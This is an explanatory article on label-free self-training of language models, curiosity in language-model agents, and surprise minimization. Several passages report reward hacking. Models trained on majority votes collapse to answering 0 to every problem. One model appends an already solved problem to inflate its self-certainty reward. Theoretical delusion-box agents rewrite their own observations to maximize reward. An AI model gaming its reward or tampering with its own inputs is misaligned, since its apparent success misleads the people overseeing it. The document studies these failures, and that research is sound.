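Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from a proposer that had not been trained to find split votes. The four-billion-parameter model achieved about a third of the mathematics gain this way, and the eight-billion-parameter model about two thirds. Most of the larger model's gain therefore came from practicing on self-written questions, and the reward for split votes added less. Without the filter in the second step, the smaller model's general reasoning score fell to 26.7, almost back to its starting score.

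### Why a task solved half the time scores highest

Absolute Zero and R-Zero reward the proposer differently. In Absolute Zero, the solver tries each task several times, and p is the share of attempts that are correct:

proposer reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

In R-Zero, p is the share of answers that match the solver's own majority:

proposer reward = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetition from a question's reward. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are near-copies of each other, the penalty for each of those questions is 0.25.

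| p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for a task that the solver gets right only once. With eight attempts per task, however, a solver with a 12.5% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight about a third of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward. The proposer's expected reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

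R-Zero's reward is highest when the solver's chance of success, p, is one half, where the entropy of the outcome reaches its maximum of one bit. The training algorithm is another reason to favor such tasks. It computes a correction for each answer by subtracting the question's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so a question that the solver always or never gets right produces no correction. The average size of the correction is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.66 at p = 0.125.

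Huang and colleagues also argue that the KL divergence between the current solver and the ideal one is at least p(1 − p) / 2β², which is largest at p = 0.5. Here β controls how closely training keeps the solver to its current behavior. In the usual version of this training, the divergence is exactly ln(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 1, it is 0.12 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.125, which supports aiming for one half. With β = 0.1, it is 4.3 nats at p = 0.5 and 6.7 at p = 0.125, so the solver can learn more from the harder task. One half is a reasonable target when training changes the solver only slightly, but it isn't always the best one.

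All of this assumes that success means finding the right answer. Suppose the proposer asks which side a fair coin landed on, and the solver answers "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. As with coin B, the solver has nothing to learn from this question. Yet with ten answers, the question gives R-Zero's proposer an average reward of about 0.75 and passes the filter about 89% of the time. Those figures are the same for an algebra problem that the solver gets right half the time, with its wrong answers all different.

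The vote usually finds the right answer to the algebra problem, and the solver learns to give that answer more often. On the coin question, training reinforces whichever answer happened to get the most votes. Unlike a random television, the question then stops looking informative, because the solver has become certain of an answer without gaining any information. The proposer can get the same reward again by writing another ambiguous question.

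R-Zero's filter removes some bad questions. Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement among the solver's answers often indicates an ambiguous or badly posed problem, and the filter discards a question if all ten answers differ. But it keeps a question with two popular answers. It also keeps a question that the solver never gets right if half of its answers share the same mistake, and the proposer receives the full reward of 1 for that question.

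Researchers have since looked for better scores. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's reward measures only the solver's uncertainty. Training on an image question that leaves the solver uncertain may not teach it when to use its tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer for disagreement among several solvers. Whether this excludes the coin question depends on how disagreement is measured. If each solver gives a single answer, the coin question splits them about as well as a hard problem does. BALD compares the solvers' probabilities instead, and would score the coin question at zero because every solver gives even odds.

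### Training a model on its own confidence

R-Zero trains a proposer to write questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and trains the solver to make its answers to those questions agree. Other methods only train the solver, using existing questions without reference answers. These methods reward confidence, which lowers entropy, whereas uncertainty sampling and curiosity select data where entropy is high.

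Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, reward a model for low entropy in its own output. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way, without any labels, did about as well as models trained by standard methods on 60,000 labeled examples. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a related reward called *self-certainty*, the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution U over all possible tokens to the model's prediction p for the next token:

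self-certainty = average over tokens of D(U ‖ p)

When a model chooses between two tokens and gives them equal probability, entropy is 1 bit and self-certainty is 0. At 90% and 10%, entropy is 0.47 bits and self-certainty is 0.74 bits. At 99% and 1%, entropy falls to 0.08 bits, while self-certainty rises to 2.33 bits and can keep growing without limit. A reward based on either measure is the same whether the favored token is right or wrong.

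They can still improve accuracy, because models tend to be right more often when they are confident. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each many times. On six, its most common answer is right and comes up in 50% of attempts. On the other four, its most common answer is wrong, and the right one comes up in 20% of attempts. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt is 38%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model now gets the other four questions wrong every time. A majority vote over the model's attempts before training would also have scored 60%.

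A model can also raise its confidence score without answering better. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tried rewarding a model for self-certainty, as computed by a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 training steps, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the average certainty while the model's accuracy collapsed. The method worked better when the model being trained also computed the reward, so that the reward changed as the model did.

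*CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, instead rewards high perplexity. It adds a bonus for responses to which the model assigned low probability, on top of the usual reward for a correct answer. The correctness reward is essential because a perplexity bonus alone would favor random text. With both, unusual correct responses receive the highest rewards, which helps preserve variety, and confident wrong responses receive the lowest. The method also gives a bonus where several estimates of the expected reward disagree. Together, the two bonuses raised scores on AIME problems by about three points.

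Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling CDE's perplexity bonus curiosity. The bonus depends on the model's own responses, while a curious agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions and chooses actions that should improve those predictions. A model can be unsure how to phrase a proof that it fully understands. The same objection applies to rewards for low entropy and self-certainty, which also measure only the model's output.

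### When confidence replaces correctness

Majority voting uses the answer a model produces most often, and so with the most confidence, as the training label. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model answer each training problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the majority. Using three sets of problems, they compared this method with the same training on the true answers, and they tested the models on other contests.

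At its best, the self-trained model roughly doubled the accuracy of the original. On two of the three sets, it matched the best results of training on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it at first improved as fast as the model trained on true answers. It then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and got much worse, while the other model kept improving. The self-trained model also peaked and then got much worse on one of the easier sets when training went through the data more than twice.

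During the collapse, the model's reward suddenly rose. Its responses had become nearly random text ending in almost the same final answer for every problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model can get the maximum reward by giving every problem the same answer. They expect training to produce this behavior whenever it is easier than learning to solve the problems.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clear example of majority voting rewarding wrong answers. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, a smaller Qwen model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In another problem, it found the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both times it then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward, because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

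*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a version of this for a single question. If training rewards the most likely answer, the probability of that answer converges to 1, whether it is right or wrong. The ten-question example suggests that, with several questions, such training can only raise a model's accuracy to that of its own majority vote. But when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on test problems without their answers, the accuracy of its majority vote also improved, so practicing on some questions must have helped with others, at least before the collapse.

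R-Zero's labels get worse even before its solver does. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the labels in the first three rounds, and Gemini judge them in all four. For the four-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
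| 4 | 46.5 | not reported | 42% |

The judges differ by up to 14 points, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but both show a steep fall. This is expected, because the proposer is rewarded for questions on which the vote is close, and a close vote is weak evidence of the right answer. As the proposer improves, it therefore finds questions with less reliable labels. When a single model played both roles, label accuracy started lower, at 63% in the first round, and fell to 33% by the third. The model's mathematics score peaked in the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

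Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started getting worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety from training only on generated text may be a more basic cause.

### Checks from outside the loop

Running code addresses the problem of wrong labels. Absolute Zero gets the correct answer by running the program in Python, so a solver that answers 0 to everything is marked wrong unless the correct answer is 0. The method also rejects a program if it gives different outputs in two runs. This is a weak test, since a program that returns a random bit gives the same output twice half the time. A list of forbidden packages also blocks some programs.

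A task can have a correct label and still not be worth learning from. Suppose a program scrambles a number in a way the solver can't work out, then returns whether the result is odd or even. The program gives the same output on every run, so Python can always produce the right answer. A solver that guesses is right half the time, so the proposer earns about 0.5 for this task and for every new one like it. Training on these tasks doesn't teach the solver a wrong rule, but it is wasted. Zhao and colleagues want the reward to measure how much the solver is expected to improve, but their formula uses only its current success rate. Measuring the solver before and after practice, as SEAL does with its notes, would identify these tasks but take much more computation.

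Checkers are also available only for some subjects. Huang and colleagues limit R-Zero to problems with objectively correct answers and consider creative writing and dialogue out of its reach. Over the few rounds they tested, R-Zero, which uses voted labels, had a higher average mathematics score than their run of Absolute Zero, which uses checked labels, for all four models. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero did better for one model, OctoThinker-3B. These results are weak evidence about longer training, where voted labels cause the most trouble.

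Smaller amounts of human-supplied data can help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer zero to five outside examples before it writes each question, to keep its questions from drifting. The solver then trains on the questions of moderate uncertainty. Huang and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when trained on human-labeled problems after R-Zero than when trained on the human-labeled problems alone.

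*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes the vote harder to exploit by asking the same question in two wordings and comparing the answers. In tests with three Qwen models, the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply, while this method's votes stayed accurate. The method makes a model less likely to end up answering 0 to everything, but doesn't rule this out, because such a model would still give matching answers to both wordings.

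The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that does best. The training reward could not have identified that version in their experiments, because it rose just as accuracy collapsed. Training without labels therefore still requires a few labeled problems to decide when to stop. Ren and colleagues describe a similar need for human input in EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its user had to discard the unproductive rules by hand.

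*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says that researchers still haven't settled when training without labels works, and that some reported gains may come from test problems in a model's earlier training data or from rewards unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by about 21 points, while rewards based on correct labels raised it by about 29. Models from other families usually gained little or nothing from such random rewards. Shafayat and colleagues used the same Qwen model, so part of the early improvement they measured may not have depended on the votes.

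## Do language-model agents look for information?

Most language-model agents in use have fixed weights while they work. A coding agent can open files, run programs and read error messages, but what it finds only adds to its context, the text the model reads before each step. The agent constantly collects data, but it might not choose its actions to gain information.

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents don't look for information. A model with fixed weights always assigns the same next-token probabilities to the same context. Developers can sample more randomly, generate many attempts and keep the best, or search a tree of possible steps, but these methods only change how they sample from those probabilities.

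One example is an agent that studies a new material. An agent that merely samples will generate many hypotheses, test them in arbitrary order and add the failures to its context. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, predict the result of each available experiment under each hypothesis, and run the experiment that best distinguishes them. BALD chooses which data points to label in the same way.

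### Five requirements for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues draw five requirements from older research on curious agents, and suggest a behavioral test for four of them:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to actions | Record the agent's prediction before it acts and compare it with the result |
| Improve those predictions from observations made during the task | Errors on held-back cases fall more than for an agent that didn't see the observations |
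| Choose actions for the improvement they should bring | Among actions equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops preferring it when researchers remove the intrinsic signal |
| Keep the improvement beyond the context window | Predictions stay accurate after a context reset, but not if researchers also erase the agent's stored memory |
| Choose what to investigate | None |

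CDE's perplexity bonus fails the first requirement because it is based on the model's own output. Voyager, an agent that saves programs in a library of skills, doesn't choose its actions to improve a prediction. AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs toward a high score, doesn't meet the fifth requirement because people supply the problem and the score. An agent needs to meet that requirement only if nobody has told it what to study.

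The third test is hard to apply to an ordinary language-model agent, which has no separate intrinsic signal that researchers could remove. For such agents, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is a weaker claim than their main thesis that current agents do not explore curiously.

### Learning from the context

The main objection to their argument is that models already learn while they work. If a prompt lists twenty flips of a bent coin, a good model's forecast for the next flip moves toward the observed frequency, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some interpret it as a form of Bayesian inference. A fixed function can learn in this sense, since Bayes' rule is itself a fixed function from observations to beliefs.

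Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two requirements, but they argue that it doesn't make the agent choose actions based on what it would learn from them, and that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context. They add that better prompts or different sampling cannot fix either problem.

The requirement that an agent keep its improvement is partly a matter of definition. An agent that chose its experiments well and then forgot everything would still have chosen them for what it would learn. The more important dispute is over how agents choose their actions, which researchers can test.

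One approach is to train a separate policy to choose observations that help an in-context learner. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, asked whether the learner's predictions are enough to compute the reward. Their proposed reward for an observation yₜ compares the learner's predictions of everything that follows, with yₜ in the context and with yₜ hidden:

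reward(yₜ) = Σ over later observations y of [ log q(y | context with yₜ) − log q(y | context without yₜ) ]

For example, coin D lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the expected information gain of the first flip is 0.53 bits. The average reward for that flip is 0.32 bits if only one more flip follows, and it rises toward 0.53 as more flips follow. A form of learning progress instead overestimates the information gain. It measures how much more probable the same result would become if the agent repeated the action, which averages 0.71 bits for coin D.

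These rewards work when an action's result depends on the action and the hidden rules, but not on the state left by earlier actions. Coin flips and label requests meet this condition, but a coding agent's commands often don't. For example, deleting a file can change what later commands do.

The reward can stay positive even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right at random, and the agent already knows this rule. Its uncertainty about the next position is 1 bit if it can see the current position, and 1.5 bits if it knows only the previous one. The reward is the difference, 0.5 bits at every step, although the information gain is zero. A picture that drifts at random could therefore attract the agent indefinitely, while television static would earn it nothing because one frame doesn't help to predict the next.

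Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in environments with both randomness and memory, no reward computed from a finite number of the learner's predictions always equals the expected information gain. The proof does not cover fully deterministic environments, where an ideal learner can use surprisal.

They tested the rewards in three settings that meet the condition: measuring an unknown function, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and a game about how potions change stones. They added noise, for example by making one color in Mastermind produce random feedback. With noise, policies trained on surprisal did worse than random choice in all three settings, while policies trained on the other two rewards still did well.

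The in-context learners were small transformers trained on simulated episodes of each task. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, and that a learner trained on randomly collected data performs worse when a policy selects its data.

### Choosing which potion to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested what models choose to learn when nobody gives them a goal. They compared 175 people with five models, each of which did the task 50 times. In each of 144 trials, the participant picked one of six potions, guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients, and then saw whether the guess was right. A surprise test at the end covered all six recipes. People received no extra payment for learning any of them.

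The table gives average scores. Goal entropy measures how evenly a participant spread its choices over the potions, with a maximum of 1.79 nats.

| Participant | Correct recipes while choosing freely | Correct recipes on the test | Goal entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.12 |
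| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and made that potion repeatedly. Its median test score was 17%, or one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose the same potion 93% of the time, though it almost never got the recipe right. Centaur, a model trained on human psychology experiments, spread its choices widely but still learned little. High entropy in an agent's choices is therefore weak evidence that it is looking for information.

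Gemini 2.5 Pro is an important exception. It learned nearly every recipe without any reward, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that fixed-weight models cannot direct their own learning. However, the experiment can't rule out that its choices came from imitating how people play such games.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's test score to only 32%, and GPT-5 chose among the potions even less. Asking the models to act like the human participants made little difference. Molinaro and colleagues' conclusions also held when they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words.

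The models hadn't been told about a test, so repeating a recipe that worked was reasonable if the aim was to make potions. Most people explored, even though they had the same information. The experiment is therefore evidence of what these models do by default, but weaker evidence of what they could do if asked to learn every recipe.

### Finding an answer and ignoring it

An agent can also come across useful information without looking for it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would find them in Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) and AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing email). In the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

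| Benchmark | Model | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% |

An agent might have a good reason to leave the file alone, such as suspecting a trap or thinking that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' written reasoning after they saw the solution. It found no cases in which an agent suspected a trap, and the agent preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. On SWE-Bench Verified, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all in more than 96% of these cases. Written reasoning is an incomplete record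 of why a model acts, but putting an instruction to read the file first in its name didn't help either.

The agents could use the solution when someone pointed it out. When the file first appeared, a message asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect on its observations raised its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. A direct instruction to run the file raised it to 95%. Compared with a basic prompt, telling the agent from the start to examine every file it found also helped, and improved its score on the ordinary benchmark from 40.0% to 44.5%.

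Those results are evidence that prompts can change how agents choose their actions. But the reminder worked partly because the researchers knew when the useful file had appeared, and nobody would know when to send one in an unfamiliar environment.

Agents were more likely to use the planted file when they reasoned more, and less likely when they were also given a file-editing tool. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on the first attempt than one trained on a broader set of tasks (44.2% and 34.5%), but used the solution command less often (3.7% and 6.3% of runs).

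Amayuelas and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents with tools don't measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. But the study measured only whether agents followed up on a useful discovery, not whether their predictions improved. Its models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### AutoDiscovery

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that uses changes in a model's beliefs to decide what to investigate. It receives a dataset, such as body-weight records from a long-running survey, but no research question:

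1. A search program picks an earlier hypothesis to build on.
2. A language model proposes a new experiment on the data and a hypothesis about its result.
3. The model answers 30 times whether the hypothesis is true.
4. The model writes code for the experiment, and the system runs it.
5. The model answers 30 more times, now with the result in its context.
6. The hypothesis earns a reward of 1 if the model's belief crossed from one side of 50% to the other, and 0 otherwise.

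The search program gives each hypothesis H a score that balances past success against the value of trying something new:

score(H) = surprises in H's branch / visits to H + C √( 2 log(visits to H's parent) / visits to H )

In AutoDiscovery, the language model supplies the hypotheses and beliefs, and a search program selects which branch to explore next. The program runs more experiments on branches that have produced surprises and on branches with few visits. The constant C sets how much weight a low visit count gets.

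With 500 experiments on each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. Agarwal and colleagues also had people with advanced technical degrees rate 1,620 hypotheses. When the search rewarded shifts in the model's beliefs, the hypotheses it found surprised the raters 67% of the time, compared with 11% when it rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising. The raters found the results of both searches about equally interesting and useful.

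Amayuelas and colleagues count AutoDiscovery among the systems that choose actions based on what they expect to learn from them. AutoDiscovery stores its results in its search tree. Of these systems, it comes closest to choosing its own questions, though people still supply the datasets.

### What a change in stated belief measures

AutoDiscovery treats each "true" or "false" as a piece of evidence about the model's belief. If the model answers "true" k₁ times out of n before the experiment and k₂ times after it, the average belief is

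before: (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

after: (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

The answers from before the experiment still count toward the belief afterward, which has odd effects when n is 30:

| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Belief before | Belief after | Counts as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | yes |
| 30 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.52 | no |
| 16 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.48 | yes |

In the second row, the model almost completely reverses a confident belief, but the hypothesis receives no reward. In the third, the hypothesis receives the full reward for a difference that could easily be chance. If the model answers "true" half the time both before and after an uninformative experiment, random variation in its answers produces a surprise about 35% of the time. A search that rewards such hypotheses has a version of the noisy-TV problem. The problem is smaller if the model answers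 nearly the same way every time, because its belief then rarely crosses 50% by chance.

Poor calibration is a different problem. A model is well calibrated if the hypotheses it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true 80% of the time. If only half of them are true, many experiments will surprise the model because it was overconfident, even if experts already know the results. Those results could still be good training data, since they correct the model's mistakes. But AutoDiscovery doesn't update the model's weights, so its findings are mainly useful to people, and the ratings are better evidence of their novelty than the size of the belief shift.

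Developers can check a model for overconfidence using answers they have already collected from it. An ideal Bayesian reasoner expects its belief after an experiment to equal, on average, its belief before. If a model calls 80% of a large set of hypotheses "true" before experiments and only 55% after, it was probably overconfident, or it gives too much weight to negative results.

A model that trusts any result in its context can also mistake a bug for a discovery. Annotators judged about 98% of the experiments they checked on one dataset to be valid and correctly coded, but a search for surprising results still selects disproportionately for the remaining errors. Suppose 10 of 500 experiments have a bug and half of those reverse the model's belief, while 10% of the sound experiments do. Bugs then affect 2% of the experiments but about 9% of the surprises. Chance patterns in the data are also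 overrepresented among the surprises if they contradict what the model believed.

A system can score a model's predictions against what happens instead of relying on the model's stated beliefs. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) does this in a text game about growing plants and feeding animals. One language model predicts the result of each action, using a list of rules written in plain language. A second model proposes changes to the rules, and the system tends to keep changes that make the observed results more probable. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, explores the game to find results that the first model predicts badly with the current rules.

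In tests with hand-written explorers, the rules always improved the predictions. Random exploration gave the worst predictions of how things grow, because it rarely produced the necessary combinations. Always pursuing the hardest combinations also worked poorly, because it left the rules too little variety to account for. Amayuelas and colleagues report that, among the trained explorers, prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because its estimates were unreliable. Levy and colleagues describe the game as deterministic, so the explorer had no random results to pursue.

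## Lowering prediction error by changing what there is to predict

The explorer in *WorldLLM* looks for results that its model predicts badly. An agent can also do the reverse and look for results that its model predicts well. For a model trained on fixed data, a lower cross entropy always means better predictions. An agent that influences its data can also lower its cross entropy by making the data easier to predict. Both routes appear in the identity

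cross entropy = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

When the data are fixed, the source distribution p is constant, so the agent can lower its prediction error only by reducing the KL divergence. If the agent's actions change p, it can also lower the entropy of p.

Suppose a news site predicts whether each reader will click on politics or sports. Half the readers are partisans, who click on politics 99% of the time. The other half have mixed tastes and click on politics 60% of the time. The site can tell the groups apart, but at first it forecasts even odds for everyone.

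| Situation | Entropy of the clicks (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Cross entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, even odds | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Both groups, habits learned | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Partisans only, even odds | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Partisans only, habits learned | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

Once the site has learned both groups' habits, no better model can bring the loss below 0.53 bits, but driving away the readers with mixed tastes brings it down to 0.08. Driving them away gains nothing while the model still forecasts even odds, so this route pays off only for a model that already predicts well. (The language models that learned to answer 0 to every problem took a similar route, with their own answers as the data.)

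### The dark-room problem

An agent that minimizes surprise could walk into a dark, silent room and stay there, because it could predict everything that happened there. Critics raised this *dark-room problem* against the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, organisms perceive, learn and act in ways that minimize free energy, an upper bound on their surprisal.

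In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark debate the objection as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston replies that surprise depends on both the organism's sensations s and its model m. A dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, whereas an organism minimizes H(s | m), its average surprise under its model. An animal that expects a varied world therefore finds the dark room surprising and leaves, though animals that evolved to live in caves stay.

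In the terms used here, H(s | m) is a cross entropy. Suppose an agent expects light with probability 0.9 at every moment. In a world that is lit 90% of the time, the agent's average surprisal is 0.47 bits. In the dark room the entropy is zero, but the KL divergence is 3.3 bits.

This reply works only while the agent keeps its expectation. If the agent starts as though it had seen nine lit moments and one dark one, and then learns from the room, its surprisal falls below 0.47 bits after 23 moments in the dark. The expectations that keep an animal out of dark rooms must therefore be hard to unlearn. Friston attributes them to evolution and to the form of the body, such as the wavelengths an eye can detect, but adds that organisms also update their priors. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples.

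Thornton objects that almost any behavior can count as reducing surprise unless we specify where the probabilities come from. He imagines camera robots at a football match, each with a pink blob in the corner of its image. A robot that judges the image by its own statistics finds nothing improbable and stays still. A second finds untextured color improbable, so it moves away and ends up filming a tartan flag in a back room. A third, which knows what normally happens at a match, recognizes the blob as a pink elephant and flees.

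Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that selection favors it. Clark replies that someone still has to specify the niche and the period over which to average. An artificial agent has no evolved expectations, so a developer has to supply them. They then amount to a goal written as a probability distribution.

### The information-gain term

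*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as several concerns, one of which is whether the theory can explain exploration. Expecting a lit world keeps an agent out of the dark, but gives it no reason to find out what lies behind a closed door. Later versions of the theory, unlike the 2012 reply, score each plan by its *expected free energy*. If p̃(y) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to an observation y, a common form is

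expected free energy = E[ −log p̃(y) ] − expected information gain

and the agent chooses the plan with the lowest value. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* claims that this solves the dark-room problem, because people don't expect to spend long in the dark, though a bat might.

Suppose the agent's preferences give light a probability of 0.9 and dark 0.1:

| Option | Surprisal under the preferences (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
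|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Sit by a lamp that flickers at random, on half the time | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Open a door to a room that is either always lit or always dark | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Go to a place known to be lit 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

If the agent had no preference between light and dark, the first term would be 1 bit for every option and the agent would open the door, after which every option would tie. Information gain gets an agent out of the dark room only while the agent has something left to learn. After that, its preferences have to keep it out.

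The table counts only information about lasting facts. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) recommends an information-gain term for every hidden variable in the agent's model, and predicts that this will steer the agent toward "diverse but predictable inputs." But if the lamp's momentary state is one of those variables, every look at the lamp yields 1 bit. The flickering lamp then always scores as well as the unopened door, so the noisy-TV problem returns.

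### When avoiding surprise is useful

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimize surprise with no other reward. Within each episode, the method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a probability model to the states the agent has visited so far.
2. Let the agent act.
3. Reward it with log p(s), where s is the new state and p is the model from step 1.
4. Add the new state to the record.

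If the model treats each square of a Tetris board separately, and a square has been empty in 19 of the last 20 states, the agent's reward is −0.07 bits for finding it empty again and −4.3 bits for finding it filled. The agent also sees the model's current settings, so it can plan for how its actions will affect later rewards.

This works in Tetris because the game is unstable. Pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, and a neglected board fills up in changing patterns. The surprise-minimizing agent learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths, and did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Two curious agents, one of them using RND, built increasingly varied piles and played worse over time. In simulations of a humanoid robot sliding toward a cliff, the surprise-minimizing agent braced itself at the edge, while the curious agents jumped off.

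A surprise minimizer may accept surprise now to avoid it later. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. The agent learned to search for the doors only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new states. Without the bonus, it didn't explore enough to discover the safe room.

To measure how unstable a world is, they took the entropy of the states visited by a surprise minimizer and by a curious agent, subtracted a random policy's entropy from each, and added the two differences. The sum was −10.4 for Tetris, where lowering entropy takes skill, and +14.3 for the Atari game Berzerk, where raising it does. They expect surprise minimization to do poorly on most Atari games, because an agent in a stable world can keep its surroundings predictable by doing very little.

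A developer can also choose the agent's expectations. When Berseth and colleagues started the model with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its Tetris pieces to imitate it. Starting the model with eight recordings of walking helped a simulated robot learn to walk with fewer falls. These starting data play the role that Friston assigns to evolved priors.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the agent choose between seeking and avoiding surprise. The agent favors whichever produces the larger percentage difference between the final entropy of the states it visits and that of a random agent. If the entropy is 10 bits for a random agent, 4 for one that avoids surprise and 12 for one that seeks it, avoiding surprise scores 60% and seeking it scores 20%. The score measures control over the environment, so an agent with a remote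 control for a noisy television could probably raise its score by pressing the button more often than a random agent does.

### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own sensors doesn't need to find a dark room. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. As part of each action, the agent writes a program d, and instead of the world's output it observes

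observation = d(world's output)

The program can pass the output through unchanged, alter it or replace it. A reinforcement-learning agent will set its observed reward to the maximum. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns a point for each correct prediction, will feed itself a sequence it can predict.

The argument about the prediction seeker relies on the result that an ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ w errors while learning to predict a world to which it initially gave probability w. Suppose the true world has prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and all the worlds with a delusion box together have 2⁻¹⁰. The agent then needs about 10 errors to become convinced that it has a box, but about 100 to learn which world it is in. After the first 10, it can write a program that outputs zeros forever and never make another error.

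Ring and Orseau assume that every possible world is a deterministic program, so in this example the box saves the agent only about 90 errors. In a world with real randomness, the errors would never stop, so the box would save the agent far more of them. Randomness therefore strengthens their claim about the prediction seeker.

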